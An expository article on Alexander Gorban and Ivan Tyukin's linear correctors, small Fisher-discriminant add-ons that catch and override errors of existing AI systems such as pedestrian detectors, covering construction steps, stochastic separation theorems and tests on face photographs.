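# Alexander Gorban's linear correctors for errors in existing AI systems

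## The problem of AI errors and the idea of an external corrector

A corrector is a small external device that engineers attach to a finished AI system to catch some of its mistakes without changing the system itself. Alexander Gorban, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, proposed the idea with several colleagues in 2016, and his group has since developed theorems, algorithms and tests for it. They call an AI system that is already built and in use a *legacy AI system*. The corrector receives signals from the legacy system and replaces or rejects its decision when the system is likely to be wrong.

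The group's usual example is a pedestrian detector, a neural network that marks people in street-camera images. A mark on a real person is a true positive, and a mark on anything else, such as a lamp post, is a false positive. False positives can do harm outside the laboratory. For example, a person wrongly matched by police face recognition may have to prove their innocence. Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018), in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, cite a report that 98% of the face-recognition matches of London's Metropolitan Police were false. They add that statisticians thought the figure probably rested on a misunderstanding, and that nobody could verify it from the published data.

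Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021) argue in *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* that it is rarely practical to fix an error like the lamp post in a big system by adding the correctly labelled image to the training data and retraining the network. A network can lose old skills while it learns a new one, so engineers must retrain it on all the original data as well as the new image. For the detector that Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2020) describe in *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*, that data consists of 114,000 pictures of pedestrians and 375,000 pictures without any. Engineers must repeat the training for every new error. The retrained network may also make mistakes that the old one did not, and nobody can tell in advance how likely this is.

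Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016), in *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, mention that whoever runs the system may have no access to its training set. This is probably the strongest reason to use an external corrector instead of retraining. A company that owns the network, the data and the hardware can retrain on a schedule and test the result before release, but a security firm that bought its detector as a finished product cannot.

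Gorban's main co-author is Ivan Tyukin, who also works on adaptive systems and computer vision, according to the University of Leicester's staff profile, *Professor Ivan Tyukin*. They start from the premise that all AI systems make errors and will continue to do so. Training data never cover everything that can happen in a street, and they go out of date. A network may also react too strongly to a signal its designers never considered. In *Augmented Artificial Intelligence*, Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin (2018) call many of these errors "non-human" because they differ from the mistakes people typically make. For example, changing a picture too slightly for the eye to notice can alter the label a network gives it.

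On this premise, better training makes errors rarer, but engineers still need a way to deal with each one that occurs. In 2021 Gorban and colleagues predicted a new "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding like those of earlier decades, if nobody solved the problem. That has not happened. Investment has continued despite continuing errors, which counts against the prediction but not the premise.

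### Situations as points in space

The proposal depends on treating every situation as a point. Engineers describe a situation, such as an image patch that the detector has marked, by a list of n numbers called the *feature vector*. The numbers may come from the legacy AI system's inputs, internal signals or outputs. In the pedestrian tests, they were 4,096 internal signals from a late layer of the network. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and n numbers fix a point in a space with n dimensions. Nobody can picture a space with 4,096 dimensions, but the same formulas give distances and angles there.

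A *linear discriminant* multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. This divides the data points with a straight line if there are two features, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane if there are more. Many learning algorithms find the weights by starting with a guess and improving it over repeated passes through the data. Fisher's discriminant instead computes them directly from the means and covariances of the features. The *covariance* of two features measures how far they rise and fall together. It is the average, over all data points, of the product of the two features' differences from their means. The covariance of a feature with itself is its variance.

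This calculation becomes unstable when features nearly duplicate each other. If one feature is a person's height in centimetres and another is the same height in inches, the points lie along a single line, and the formula divides by a number close to zero. Engineers therefore compute the *principal components*, the directions in which the data vary most, and drop the directions with almost no variation. They then apply *whitening*, which rescales the remaining directions so that each has variance one and no two are correlated. This turns a long, tilted cloud of points into a roughly round one.

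Most theorems about learning also assume that data are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d. Independence means that one data point carries no information about the next, and identical distribution means that all points come from the same unchanging source. Rolls of a single die meet both conditions, but street video does not meet either, because each frame closely resembles the one before it and streets look different in winter and summer. Gorban and colleagues thank Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, for the remark that real data flows are typically far from i.i.d., and they try to prove what they can without this assumption.

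### The two parts of a corrector

In the 2018 design by Gorban and colleagues, a corrector consists of a classifier and a new decision rule. The classifier separates situations where the legacy AI system has a high risk of error from those where it works normally. It learns from many normal situations and a much smaller set of known errors, perhaps only one. The decision rule applies only to the high-risk situations. If the system falsely detects a pedestrian, for example, the rule can simply be to discard the detection.

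The classifier is the universal part of the corrector, since the same construction works for both a pedestrian detector and a medical scanner. The decision rule depends on the task, and the theory gives engineers little guidance on designing it. This hardly matters for a detector that answers only yes or no, because once a "yes" is known to be wrong, the right answer is "no". A system that chooses among a thousand labels is harder to correct, because knowing that one label is wrong still leaves 999 others.

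Gorban and colleagues write that errors may be identified through human inspection, the judgement of other AI systems, or signals of success or failure from the outside world, but they leave how to identify them outside the scope of their work. A corrector therefore deals with errors that have already been found and with new situations that resemble them.

The 2018 paper lists four requirements for an ideal corrector. It should

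- be simple;
- leave the legacy AI system's skills undamaged where that system works well;
- learn quickly, without iteration;
- allow engineers to fix new mistakes without undoing earlier fixes.

Because the legacy AI system remains intact inside the combined one, engineers can also return to the original system by removing the corrector. After retraining, they can go back only if they kept a copy of the old network.

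The list of requirements for a corrector changed between the two core papers. In 2016 Gorban and colleagues listed five, including low computational demands, parts that engineers could reuse inside the original system, and the ability to *generalise*, that is, to catch errors not seen before. The 2018 list omits generalisation and adds the protection of earlier fixes. Generalisation still matters a good deal. Engineers choose a threshold, α, that sets how closely a new case must resemble the known error. If the corrector reacts only to the original image of the lamp post, it is harmless but nearly useless, because that exact image will not recur. A looser setting lets it catch the next lamp post, but sooner or later it will also discard a real pedestrian who resembles one. Gorban and colleagues reported a fairly encouraging result in 2020, that one corrector often prevents some new mistakes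 as well, because mistakes are correlated.

### Cascades, and a cloud around a core

One corrector can handle several errors, and the group advises engineers to sort the errors into clusters of similar cases first. For further errors they stack correctors. The legacy AI system together with its first corrector counts as a new legacy AI system, to which engineers can attach a second corrector, and then a third. Gorban and his colleagues call the stack a *cascade*. (In the 2016 paper the word also has a narrower meaning: two linear units inside a single corrector, which reacts only when both of them agree.)

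Gorban and colleagues hope to meet the fourth requirement with the cascade, since adding a later corrector doesn't require altering an earlier one, but the cascade doesn't guarantee that the requirement is met. A linear discriminant divides the whole feature space in two, so the regions that two correctors cover will generally overlap, and in the overlap the outer corrector can overrule the inner one. Real situations should seldom fall there when there are few correctors and many dimensions. The risk grows with the number of correctors, and they concede that if a system makes too many mistakes, its correctors can conflict, and the system then needs retraining with the new samples.

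This concession fits Gorban and colleagues' picture of how AI systems will develop. They imagine a *core system*, such as a large neural network, which takes much time, computation and data to build, surrounded by a "cloud" of correctors that take little of each. A corrector is added whenever an error turns up. The correctors are meant to reduce errors and keep the core system useful for longer as the world changes.

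*Augmented Artificial Intelligence* adds a way to remove the cloud of correctors once it has grown large. The core system with all its correctors acts as a teacher and labels real or simulated examples. The same core system without correctors is the student, and it learns from those labels by ordinary iterative training. If the student has enough capacity, it acquires the skills of the cloud and returns to service without it. Engineers still retrain the system, but they can do so occasionally and for many errors at once, instead of deciding whether to retrain after each reported error.

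### From Bellman's curse to a fourth surprise

The geometry of high-dimensional spaces may allow a single hyperplane to separate one error from hundreds of thousands of correct decisions, though this is not obvious. Mathematicians first saw high dimensions as a problem. In 1957 Richard Bellman, who worked on optimisation, complained of the "curse of dimensionality". A problem with n yes-or-no attributes has 2ⁿ combinations to check, which is about a million when n is 20 and more than 10¹⁵ when n is 50, so searches that work with a few variables soon become impractical as more are added.

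A more optimistic view of high dimension came four decades later. Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, trace it to the mathematician Paul Kainen, who in 1997 gave examples where high dimension makes computation easier, and to a lecture on the "curses and blessings" of dimensionality that the statistician David Donoho gave at the turn of the millennium. Both drew on an effect that physicists knew from the theory of gases and mathematicians call the concentration of measure. In high dimensions, random points concentrate in thin layers. If a ball's radius shrinks by a tenth, the smaller ball holds 73% of the original volume in three dimensions but about 0.003% in a hundred, so nearly every random point in the original hundred-dimensional ball lies close to the surface.

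In 2009 Donoho and Jared Tanner described the property of high-dimensional data that matters for correctors. When points are drawn from a normal distribution in high dimension, with high probability every point is a corner of the shape that encloses them all. A hyperplane can therefore separate any point from the rest, even when the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension. In two dimensions, few points can be separated this way. If you scatter a thousand random points on a sheet of paper and stretch a rubber band around them, the band touches only a few, and no straight line can cut off a point in the middle from all the others. Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi had proved a similar high-dimensional result for points in a ball some twenty years earlier.

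If the point is an error and all the others are correct decisions, their result means that a linear discriminant can separate the error from the rest. The result does not give the weights, so engineers would still have to find them by an iterative method for each new error. In 2016 Gorban's group added that Fisher's discriminant, which requires no search, is enough, a finding they call "surprise number four". The first proofs covered only points spread evenly through a ball, and real data are not distributed this way.

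*Information Sciences* published the two core papers in reverse order. The group posted the one-trial paper, with the proposal and the first theorems, in October 2016, but it appeared in the journal only in 2019. The paper published in 2018 is the later work, and it extends the theorems to much wider families of distributions and answers a question that Donoho and Tanner had left open. Later research includes *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (2024), in which the corrector compares how correct and incorrect decisions spread along a chosen direction in the feature space.

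### What Leicester announced in 2017

A short 2017 paper in *Neural Networks*, containing some of the early theorems, brought the proposal to public notice. The University of Leicester wrote in a news item, *New theorems could help robots to correct errors on-the-fly*, that the research could let robots correct errors instantaneously, keep their existing knowledge, and spread new knowledge among themselves. Gorban compared this with the way people ("at least, the best of us") learn from a mistake at once and do not repeat it. Tyukin spoke of fast, reversible corrections that damage nothing, and said, "No such technology existed until now."

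The university named the chip designer ARM as an industrial partner. Richard Burton, who co-wrote the one-trial paper, worked there. Flaherty reports in *Startup taps ARM computer vision for deep learning skills* that his co-author Ilya Romanenko had led ARM's computer-vision research after the company bought his previous employer, Apical, in 2016. REF 2021's *Novel Concentration of Measure theorems enabling high-accuracy technologies for smart video analytics*, an entry in a British database on the effects of university research, lists two grants for the work from the state agency Innovate UK, of £179,135 and £206,176. By 2020 Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin had reported patenting the use of correctors in image processing with their industrial partners.

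*Knowledge Transfer Between Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2018) describes the method behind the promise that robots would learn from each other. One AI system acts as teacher and another as student, and the student receives a corrector where their answers differ. The student acquires the teacher's mistakes as well as its skills, so how well the method works depends on the choice of teacher.

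The claim that errors can be corrected "instantaneously" needs qualification. Fisher's discriminant is quick to calculate, but someone must first find and label the error, which may be the slow part in a busy video stream. Existing skills are preserved only with high probability, which depends on how the data are distributed in the feature space. A year after claiming that no such technology had existed, Gorban and colleagues acknowledged older related methods such as cascade correlation, which adds new units to a neural network to reduce its remaining errors. The advance they then claimed was that a corrector needs no computationally intensive training.

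## How to build a corrector, step by step

Most of the work in building a corrector is preparing the data. After that, recognising an error takes one weighted sum and one comparison. *Fast Construction of Correcting Ensembles for Legacy Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure in most detail, and both core papers follow the same outline.

### Collecting the cases

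Engineers run the legacy AI system on real inputs, record a feature vector for each decision, and label the decision as correct or an error. The inputs should be new to the system, because a large network may make few mistakes on its training data. The pedestrian detector classified all of its training images correctly, so Gorban and colleagues took false positives from a separate test set and from street video.

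The correct cases should be of the kind the corrector will check. The pedestrian corrector receives only image patches that the network has marked as pedestrians, so its correct cases are 114,000 pictures of real pedestrians and include no pictures of empty streets. The corrector also cannot find a pedestrian the network has missed, because unmarked patches never reach it.

### Centring, trimming and whitening

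Engineers first subtract the mean of the data from every vector, because the later comparison relies on the data being centred on zero. If whitened data in 100 dimensions had a mean 30 units from zero, any two vectors would look alike because both would contain the same large offset. A corrector with α = 0.8 would then flag nearly every correct case.

The next step is to drop the minor principal components. The discriminant's weights depend on the inverse of the covariance matrix, which holds the covariance of every pair of features. The matrix has no inverse if some features exactly duplicate others or if there are fewer cases than features, and near-duplicate features make the weights unstable. Gorban and colleagues found that the pedestrian detector's 4,096 features gave an extremely unstable matrix despite the large number of cases.

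There is no agreed rule for how many components to keep. The Kaiser–Guttman test keeps those with more than the average variance, and the broken-stick test keeps those with more variance than they would get if the total were divided at random. On the pedestrian data the tests suggested 45 and 13 components. The team tried 50 and 2,000. In 2018 Gorban and colleagues used a simpler criterion on photographs of faces, and kept every component with at least a tenth of the largest variance, which reduced 128 features to 57. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

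Keeping too many components leaves the instability in place, while keeping too few removes dimensions the discriminant needs to separate errors from correct cases. As a rough guide, Gorban and Tyukin suggest that about 100 dimensions after whitening should be enough for up to a million cases. They add that engineers must still test the finished system, because it is practically impossible to check the assumptions about the data beforehand.

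Whitening then divides each remaining coordinate by its standard deviation. Trimming has to come first because whitening would magnify a component with a variance of 0.0001 a hundredfold, and that component may be only noise. When Gorban and colleagues skipped whitening on the pedestrian data in 2016, correctors built for a single false positive also discarded about 2% of the real pedestrians. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin note in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020) that approximate whitening does not qualitatively change the separability of the data, as long as the covariance matrix is still safe to invert.

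For irregular data, Tyukin and colleagues add an optional step that scales every vector to length one, so that only its direction counts. Engineers must store the mean, the components and the scaling factors from whichever steps they use, and apply the same ones to every new case.

### Flagging a new case and acting on it

Let x be the prepared vector of a known error and y that of a new case. Their *inner product*, written (x,y), is the sum x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ. The corrector flags the new case if

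(x,y) > α(x,x).

The rule measures how far y lies from the centre of the data in the direction of x. With α = 0.8, the corrector flags every case that lies at least 80% as far in that direction as the known error, however much the two differ in other directions.

The same rule can be written for data that engineers have centred and trimmed but not whitened. If C is the covariance matrix of the correct cases and m their mean, Fisher's weights for a single error are

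w = C⁻¹(x − m).

For whitened data, m is zero and C is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The weights are then the coordinates of the error, so the method needs no training in the usual sense.

The right response to a flagged case depends on the task. In the pedestrian tests, the corrector reversed the decision by turning the detection score negative, which deleted the mark from the picture. Tyukin and colleagues also list swapping the label and raising an alarm as options. The corrector in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* withholds the decision so that a person or another AI system can make it. Withholding seems safer where a wrong correction could hurt someone. If the original decision was right, withholding it takes a little of an expert's time, whereas deleting the mark on a real pedestrian could cause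 an accident.

### A worked example

The effect of dimension is easiest to see on ideal data. Suppose the whitened correct cases follow a normal distribution in which each of the n coordinates is independent, with mean zero and variance one. For an error x of typical length, (x,x) is the sum of n squares that average one, so it is about n. The corrector with α = 0.8 therefore flags a case y if (x,y) exceeds about 0.8n.

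For a random correct case y, the terms of (x,y) are equally likely to be negative or positive, so the sum has mean zero. Its variance is x₁² + … + xₙ², which is again n, so its standard deviation is √n. The corrector falsely flags a correct case only if (x,y) lies more than 0.8n/√n = 0.8√n standard deviations above its mean.

- In dimension 10, this is 2.5 standard deviations. The probability is about 0.006, or some 57 correct cases in 10,000.
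- In dimension 25, it is 4 standard deviations, with a probability of about 0.00003.
- In dimension 100, it is 8 standard deviations, with a probability of about 6 in 10¹⁶.

For the 114,000 pedestrians, these rates would mean about 650 false flags in dimension 10, four in dimension 25 and practically none in dimension 100. The threshold grows in proportion to the dimension n, but the random scatter grows only in proportion to √n, so each added dimension makes an accidental match less likely. Real data rarely give results this good, and even many features may contain few useful dimensions. In the 2024 test on pictures of broken pottery, 14 components accounted for 99.87% of the variance of 512 features.

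### Choosing α

The same calculation shows what engineers pay for a looser threshold.

| Dimension | False flags per million correct cases, α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57,000 | 5,700 | 1,300 |
| 25 | 6,200 | 32 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.3 | under a billionth | under a billionth |

In return, a lower α lets the corrector catch more similar errors. Suppose a new error in dimension 100 has a correlation of 0.9 with the old one and otherwise differs from it randomly. A corrector with α = 0.8 would catch it about 99% of the time, and one with α = 0.95 only about 13% of the time. In high dimension, then, a strict α misses many similar errors to prevent false flags that would hardly ever occur, but in dimension 10 the choice is much harder.

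The 2018 face data show a similar pattern outside the ideal case. The set contains 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, and Gorban and colleagues built a discriminant for each photograph. With α = 0.8, 4,058 discriminants also picked out at least one other picture, and in all but 55 of these cases, every extra picture showed the same person. With α = 0.99, only 10 discriminants picked out another picture, and 5 of them picked out a different person. If we treat pictures of the same person as similar errors, the looser setting let about 4,000 more discriminants pick out only similar errors, while 50 more picked out an unrelated one. However, the network that produced the features had learned to place pictures of the same person close together, and the errors of an ordinary AI system may not be grouped so neatly.

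### Several errors in one discriminant

Engineers who have found 25 errors can build a discriminant for each, or try to cover them all with one. Fisher's weights for a group of errors are

w = (C + E)⁻¹(e − m),

where C and m are again the covariance matrix and mean of the correct cases, and E and e are those of the errors. (For a single error, E is zero and e is x, which gives the earlier formula.) Engineers then compute the weighted sum for each error in the group and use the smallest one as the threshold. This guarantees that the discriminant flags every error it was built on, but a single untypical error can pull the threshold down and expose many correct cases. The 2024 method avoids this by letting engineers decide what share of the known errors to catch. In the pottery test they chose shares between 78% and 96%, depending on the type of pot.

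Whether errors can share a discriminant depends mainly on how similar their directions are. In the Gaussian example with 100 dimensions, a hyperplane through a single error lies 10 standard deviations from the centre of the data. For 25 errors at right angles to one another, the common hyperplane lies only 2 standard deviations from the centre, and about 2.3% of correct cases fall on the wrong side. If each pair of errors is at an angle of 60 degrees instead, the distance is 7.2 standard deviations, and only about 3 in 10 trillion correct cases fall on the wrong side. Gorban and Tyukin show that the distance for unrelated errors is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, while positively correlated errors can share a discriminant almost regardless of how many there are.

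Tyukin and colleagues first sort the errors into clusters using *k-means*, a standard algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres. They then build one discriminant per cluster, and the corrector acts if any discriminant flags the case. They discard any discriminant whose threshold lies too close to the centre of the data, which leaves some errors uncorrected but protects cases the system got right.

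Engineers also have to choose the number of clusters. If there are too few, unrelated errors are grouped together, and if there are too many, each discriminant fits only one or two past errors and helps little with new ones. Tyukin and colleagues saw signs of the second problem with a network that reads the digits of American Sign Language. Adding clusters kept improving the results on the 1,408 errors used to build the corrector, but the improvement on new images levelled off. Most of the errors were nearly at right angles to each other, so they had little cluster structure. Engineers can detect this levelling off only if they keep some labelled cases for testing.

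### Joining two discriminants with "and"

Sometimes a discriminant flags a few correct cases along with the error. Engineers can then add a second discriminant that separates the error from just those cases, and have the corrector act only when both flag the input. In n dimensions, a hyperplane can separate a point from up to n others unless the points are specially arranged, so the second discriminant is easy to find if the first flags fewer than n correct cases. In the Gaussian example with 25 dimensions and 100,000 correct cases, the first would flag about three correct cases, and one more hyperplane could exclude them all.

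Gorban and colleagues call this a two-neuron corrector because an artificial neuron also computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. They require the two sets of weights to be uncorrelated, which means that the hyperplanes meet at a right angle. Without this condition, the problem would always have a solution, but a nearly useless one. If the data were dots on a sheet of paper, two lines crossing at a very sharp angle could isolate any dot, even one surrounded by others, because the wedge between the lines can be as thin as necessary. The weights of the two discriminants would then be almost exact opposites, and a small change in either could move the error outside the wedge. A similar new error would probably also fall outside the wedge.

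To build such a pair, Tyukin and colleagues project the errors and the wrongly flagged cases onto the original hyperplane and look for a line that separates them there. In their test they used the perceptron algorithm, which adjusts its weights over repeated passes. This weakens the claim that correctors need no iterative training, although the algorithm processes only a small part of the data.

### Fisher's discriminant or a support vector machine

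An alternative to Fisher's discriminant is a *support vector machine*, which searches for the hyperplane with the widest gap between two classes. Fisher's discriminant uses only the means and covariances, so it can fail to separate two classes even when a suitable hyperplane exists. A support vector machine can find that hyperplane, but its position depends on the cases closest to the boundary, so a few mislabelled cases there can affect it strongly. *Weakly Supervised Learners* favours Fisher's discriminant for its stability, provided that the covariance matrices are safe to invert.

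In theory, Fisher's discriminant also takes less computation than a support vector machine. According to the 2018 paper by Gorban and colleagues, the work needed to compute the covariance matrix grows in proportion to the number of cases, and inverting the matrix takes at most about n³ operations for n features. The work for a support vector machine grows between quadratically and cubically with the number of cases. With ten times as many cases, the covariance matrix would take ten times as much work to compute, while the support vector machine would take 100 to 1,000 times as much. The gap may be smaller in practice, since Gorban and Tyukin cite experiments in which the computation for support vector machines grew linearly or more slowly.

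The method saves computation more dependably when errors turn up one at a time. Engineers can invert the covariance matrix of the correct cases once and reuse the result, so each new error takes a single matrix multiplication, whereas a support vector machine requires solving a new optimisation problem every time.

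## What the theorems guarantee, and how to check that data meet their conditions

In the worked example, the corrector had a very large safety margin because the data were normally distributed. Real feature vectors rarely are, so Gorban's group looked for results that assume less, which they call *stochastic separation theorems*. Each gives conditions under which a linear discriminant can almost surely separate a random point in high dimension from a large set of others. The simplest takes a few lines to prove.

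### The ball that each correct case rules out

Suppose engineers have centred the data and shrunk every vector by the same factor, so that all cases fit into the *unit ball*, the ball of radius one around the centre. (Shrinking them all equally does not change which cases a corrector flags.) Let y be a correct case. A corrector built on an error x will wrongly flag y if (x,y) > α(x,x). Completing the square turns this into

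‖x − y/(2α)‖ < ‖y‖/(2α),

where ‖y‖ is the length of y. The errors that cannot be separated from y therefore fill a ball with radius ‖y‖/(2α), which Gorban and colleagues call the excluded volume.

Since y is at most one unit long, the radius is at most 1/(2α). Volume in n dimensions is proportional to the nth power of the radius, so each correct case rules out at most a fraction (1/(2α))ⁿ of the unit ball. With α = 0.9, that is 31% in two dimensions but less than 2 parts in 10¹³ in fifty. If the error is equally likely to lie anywhere in the ball, the probability that N correct cases rule it out is at most N times this fraction. So if N is less than θ(2α)ⁿ, the error is separable from all of them with probability above 1 − θ.

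With α = 0.9 and θ = 0.01, this covers about 6 × 10¹⁰ correct cases in dimension 50, but only about 120 in dimension 16. It covers nothing if α is 0.5 or less, because a single excluded ball can then be as large as the unit ball.

The correct cases can be arranged in any way within the unit ball, as long as the error is random. The one-trial paper had made the stronger assumption that all the points were drawn independently and uniformly from the ball. There Gorban and colleagues placed a hyperplane at 0.8 of the radius, perpendicular to the direction of the error. In dimension 50, the error lies beyond that distance with probability 0.99999, and any other point falls on the error's side of the hyperplane with probability at most 4 in 10¹². A random point is therefore separable from a billion others with probability about 0.996. If every point must be separable from all the rest, the set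 has to be much smaller. For 1,000 points in dimension 50, they put the probability of this above 0.985.

### Data that are not evenly spread

The 2018 paper allows the error's probability density to exceed the uniform density by a factor of up to C/rⁿ, where r lies between 1/(2α) and 1 and C is a constant. The number of correct cases must then stay below θ(2αr)ⁿ/C. Grechuk and colleagues calculate this for α = 0.8, r = 0.75 and C = 1. In dimension 100, the density can be 3 trillion times the uniform density in places, and a random error is still separable from 828,180 cases with 99% probability. In dimension 50, the guarantee covers only 91 cases with the same settings.

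A density limit of 3 trillion times the uniform density is still strict in dimension 100. A ball with half the unit ball's radius has less than 1 part in 10³⁰ of its volume, so even at that limit an error would land there with a probability of about 2 in 10¹⁸. The theorem therefore excludes errors that cluster in a ball of that size, although engineers hope for such clusters when they want one corrector to catch many errors. Outliers cause a similar problem. If a few cases lie ten times as far out as the rest, the unit ball has to include them, and most of the data then occupy only 10⁻ⁿ of its volume in dimension n.

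The paper's most general condition is *SMeared Absolute Continuity*, or SmAC. Roughly, sets of tiny volume must not have high probability. More exactly, there must be constants A, B and C, the same for every dimension n and with B below 1, such that a point has probability at most CBⁿ of falling outside the unit ball, or into a given convex set with at most Aⁿ of the ball's volume, wherever the other points are. Donoho and Tanner had left open the question of which distributions behave like the normal distribution, and this condition answered it.

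The proof uses Bárány and Füredi's result that the smallest convex shape enclosing a moderate number of points in a high-dimensional ball has very little volume. Under SmAC, a further point seldom falls inside that shape, and a hyperplane can cut off any point outside it. Their volume estimate limits the theorem to at most 1.05ⁿ points in n dimensions, which is 16 points in dimension 57. The 114,000 pedestrians would need at least 239 dimensions. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable hyperplane exists, not that Fisher's discriminant will find it.

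The paper has a theorem on Fisher's discriminant for *log-concave* distributions, those whose density has a concave logarithm. These distributions have a single peak and tails that fall at least exponentially, and they include the normal distribution. After whitening, the number of separable points grows at least as fast as a constant raised to the power √n, so doubling the exponent takes four times as many dimensions. Grechuk and colleagues later showed that no theorem for the whole family can do substantially better. In their counterexample, the features are independent and have exponential tails, and occasionally one feature is so large in two points at once that it outweighs all the others in their inner product. If the tails fall as fast as those of the normal distribution, the exponent is again proportional to n.

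Another theorem covers points that start in any arrangement, even all in one plane, and are each moved a random distance in a random direction. It applies to heavily clustered data but needs many dimensions. For 100,000 points and shifts of up to half the ball's radius, the theorem gives no useful guarantee in dimension 500, but the guarantee reaches 99.98% in dimension 1,000. For shifts of up to a tenth of the radius, it takes about 20,000 dimensions to reach 96%. Each discriminant must also be centred on the point's original position, which engineers working with real data could only estimate, for example from the middle of a cluster.

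### Sharper bounds

The 2018 theorems often left their constants unspecified, and some earlier bounds were too cautious to be useful. In one example, with 500 independent features of the greatest possible variance, the old bound guaranteed that 141 points could be separated. Grechuk and colleagues raised this to more than 48 million. For normal data in dimension 100 with α = 0.9, they raised the bound from 276,671 points to 1,141,060. The new figure is exact in that, with any more points, the expected number of inseparable pairs reaches 0.01.

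They also calculated how large a set can be and still be *Fisher-separable*, meaning that each point's own Fisher's discriminant separates it from all the others. The table gives the sizes guaranteed with 99% probability at α = 0.8.

| Dimension | Evenly spread in a ball | Normal distribution | Density up to (1/0.75)ⁿ times the even one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17,927 | 164 | 9 |
| 100 | 2.2 billion | 93,806 | 910 |
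| 200 | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 26 billion | 8.2 million |

The number of points that can be separated depends heavily on how the data are distributed. In dimension 100, an engineer who wrongly assumed evenly spread data would expect to separate over 20,000 times as many points as a normal distribution allows.

The new theorems also cover mixtures, which have several peaks. Each part must have tails like those of the normal distribution and a centre not too far from the centre of the whole. Grechuk and colleagues consider these conditions general enough for most practical purposes. They also warn that the same geometry makes high-dimensional AI systems vulnerable to hidden changes.

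### From a random point to a real error

The theorems treat the error as a random draw, and I think it's fair to call this their weakest link with practice.

 

A false positive is something the network took for a pedestrian, so its features may well lie among those of real pedestrians, where a random point would almost never fall. Suppose the correct cases are evenly spread through the unit ball in dimension 50, and an error lies halfway between the centre and the surface. With α = 0.9, the hyperplane is 0.45 from the centre, and by the formula in the one-trial paper, up to 0.17% of correct cases may lie beyond it, or about 200 of the 114,000 pedestrians. The theorem still holds, because a random point has only about 1 chance in 10¹⁵ of lying so close to the centre, but it gives little assurance about an error that does lie there.

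The worked example avoided this problem by giving the error a typical length. If the error is instead drawn at random from the same normal distribution, the average risk of flagging a correct case in dimension 100 at α = 0.8 rises from 6 in 10¹⁶ to about 1 in 10¹², because of the rare errors that fall near the centre.

Engineers can test the corrector on correct cases they have already recorded by counting the false flags, without needing a theorem. They also want to know how it will treat future cases, such as next month's pedestrians. Read literally, the excluded-volume argument covers future cases too, because the correct cases can be any points in the ball, but its probability is an average over random errors. For one particular error, a low count of false flags on recorded cases carries over only if future cases come from the same distribution, and a change of season or camera could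 break that condition.

The theorems also give no reason to expect that a corrector will catch similar errors. Under their assumptions, a second error is another random point in the ball, so the first error's discriminant will almost surely miss it. A corrector can generalise only because real errors are less random than the theorems assume.

Gorban and colleagues accepted much of this in 2021. They wrote that the distribution of high-dimensional data is almost never known, and that there are never enough observations to reconstruct it without strong simplifying assumptions. *Технология коррекции ошибок систем искусственного интеллекта*, a Russian-language poster by Gorban, Tyukin and Stasenko on correcting AI errors, gives a rule of thumb for practical use. The theorems hold if the distribution has no heavy tails and sets of small volume do not have high probability. The data's dimension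 must also be much larger than the logarithm of the number of cases, which is about 12 for the 114,000 pedestrians. The 2024 method uses bounds that need no assumption about dimension. Engineers can easily look for outliers, but they have no practical way to measure the probability of every small region in 50 dimensions.

### Separating whole clusters

For clustered data, the 2018 paper recommends finding the clusters, training a classifier to assign each new case to one of them, and building discriminants within each cluster. In Gorban and colleagues' experience, this works much better than applying the theorems to the whole data set.

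In 2021 Gorban and colleagues proved theorems that replace points with small balls. A discriminant must then separate every point in the error's ball from every point in all the other balls. This answers part of the objection about similar errors, because the guarantee covers any new error that falls in the same ball as the old one. However, it covers far fewer balls than single points. With α = 0.9, r = 0.9 and 99% probability, the theorem for single points covers about 300 million correct cases in dimension 50. If each point becomes a ball with a tenth of the unit ball's radius, the number falls to 30 balls. In dimension 100 it is about 92,600 balls, and in dimension 25 the theorem does not cover even one. Each ball can hold any number of cases, so 30 balls may be enough for data with a few tight groups.

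The group proved a similar theorem for long, thin clusters, modelled as ellipsoids. It requires that the position of a cluster's centre remain uncertain once its orientation is known. Otherwise separation can fail completely, because a long cluster that points straight at the centre of the data may reach that centre, and then no discriminant of this kind can separate it.

### Measuring separability on photographs of faces

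Nobody can verify the conditions directly, but engineers can measure how separable their data are. Gorban and colleagues did this for the 13,233 face photographs described earlier, from the Labeled Faces in the Wild collection, using the same 57 principal components after whitening.

| Threshold α | Inseparable from some other photograph | Inseparable from a photograph of someone else |
|---|---|---|
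| 0.8 | 30.7% | 0.42% |
| 0.9 | 5.7% | 0.10% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| 0.99 | 0.08% | 0.04% |

At the looser settings, nearly all the inseparable photographs were inseparable only from other photographs of the same person. The discriminants generalised where separation failed, as the argument about a second random error suggests they would.

To find the *effective dimension*, the team looked for a simple distribution whose points are as hard to separate as the photographs. They scaled every vector to length one and calculated p, the share of ordered pairs in which the first photograph's discriminant also picks out the second. For points spread evenly over the surface of a ball in n dimensions, p is approximately

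(1 − α²)^((n−1)/2) / (α√(2π(n−2))).

At α = 0.8, the photographs gave p = 0.000076, or about 13,000 of 175 million pairs. The formula gives nearly the same value for n = 16, so the effective dimension is about 16. At α = 0.9 it is 14. If only photographs of other people count, the effective dimension is 27 at α = 0.8 and 19 at α = 0.9.

The 57 components thus behaved like 14 to 27 dimensions. With α = 0.9 and 99% probability, the excluded-volume theorem would cover over 3 trillion cases in dimension 57 but only 37 in dimension 14, so an engineer who counted components would greatly overestimate the guarantee. But 94% of the photographs were separable from all 13,232 others at α = 0.9, which shows that data can separate well even where the theorem guarantees very little.

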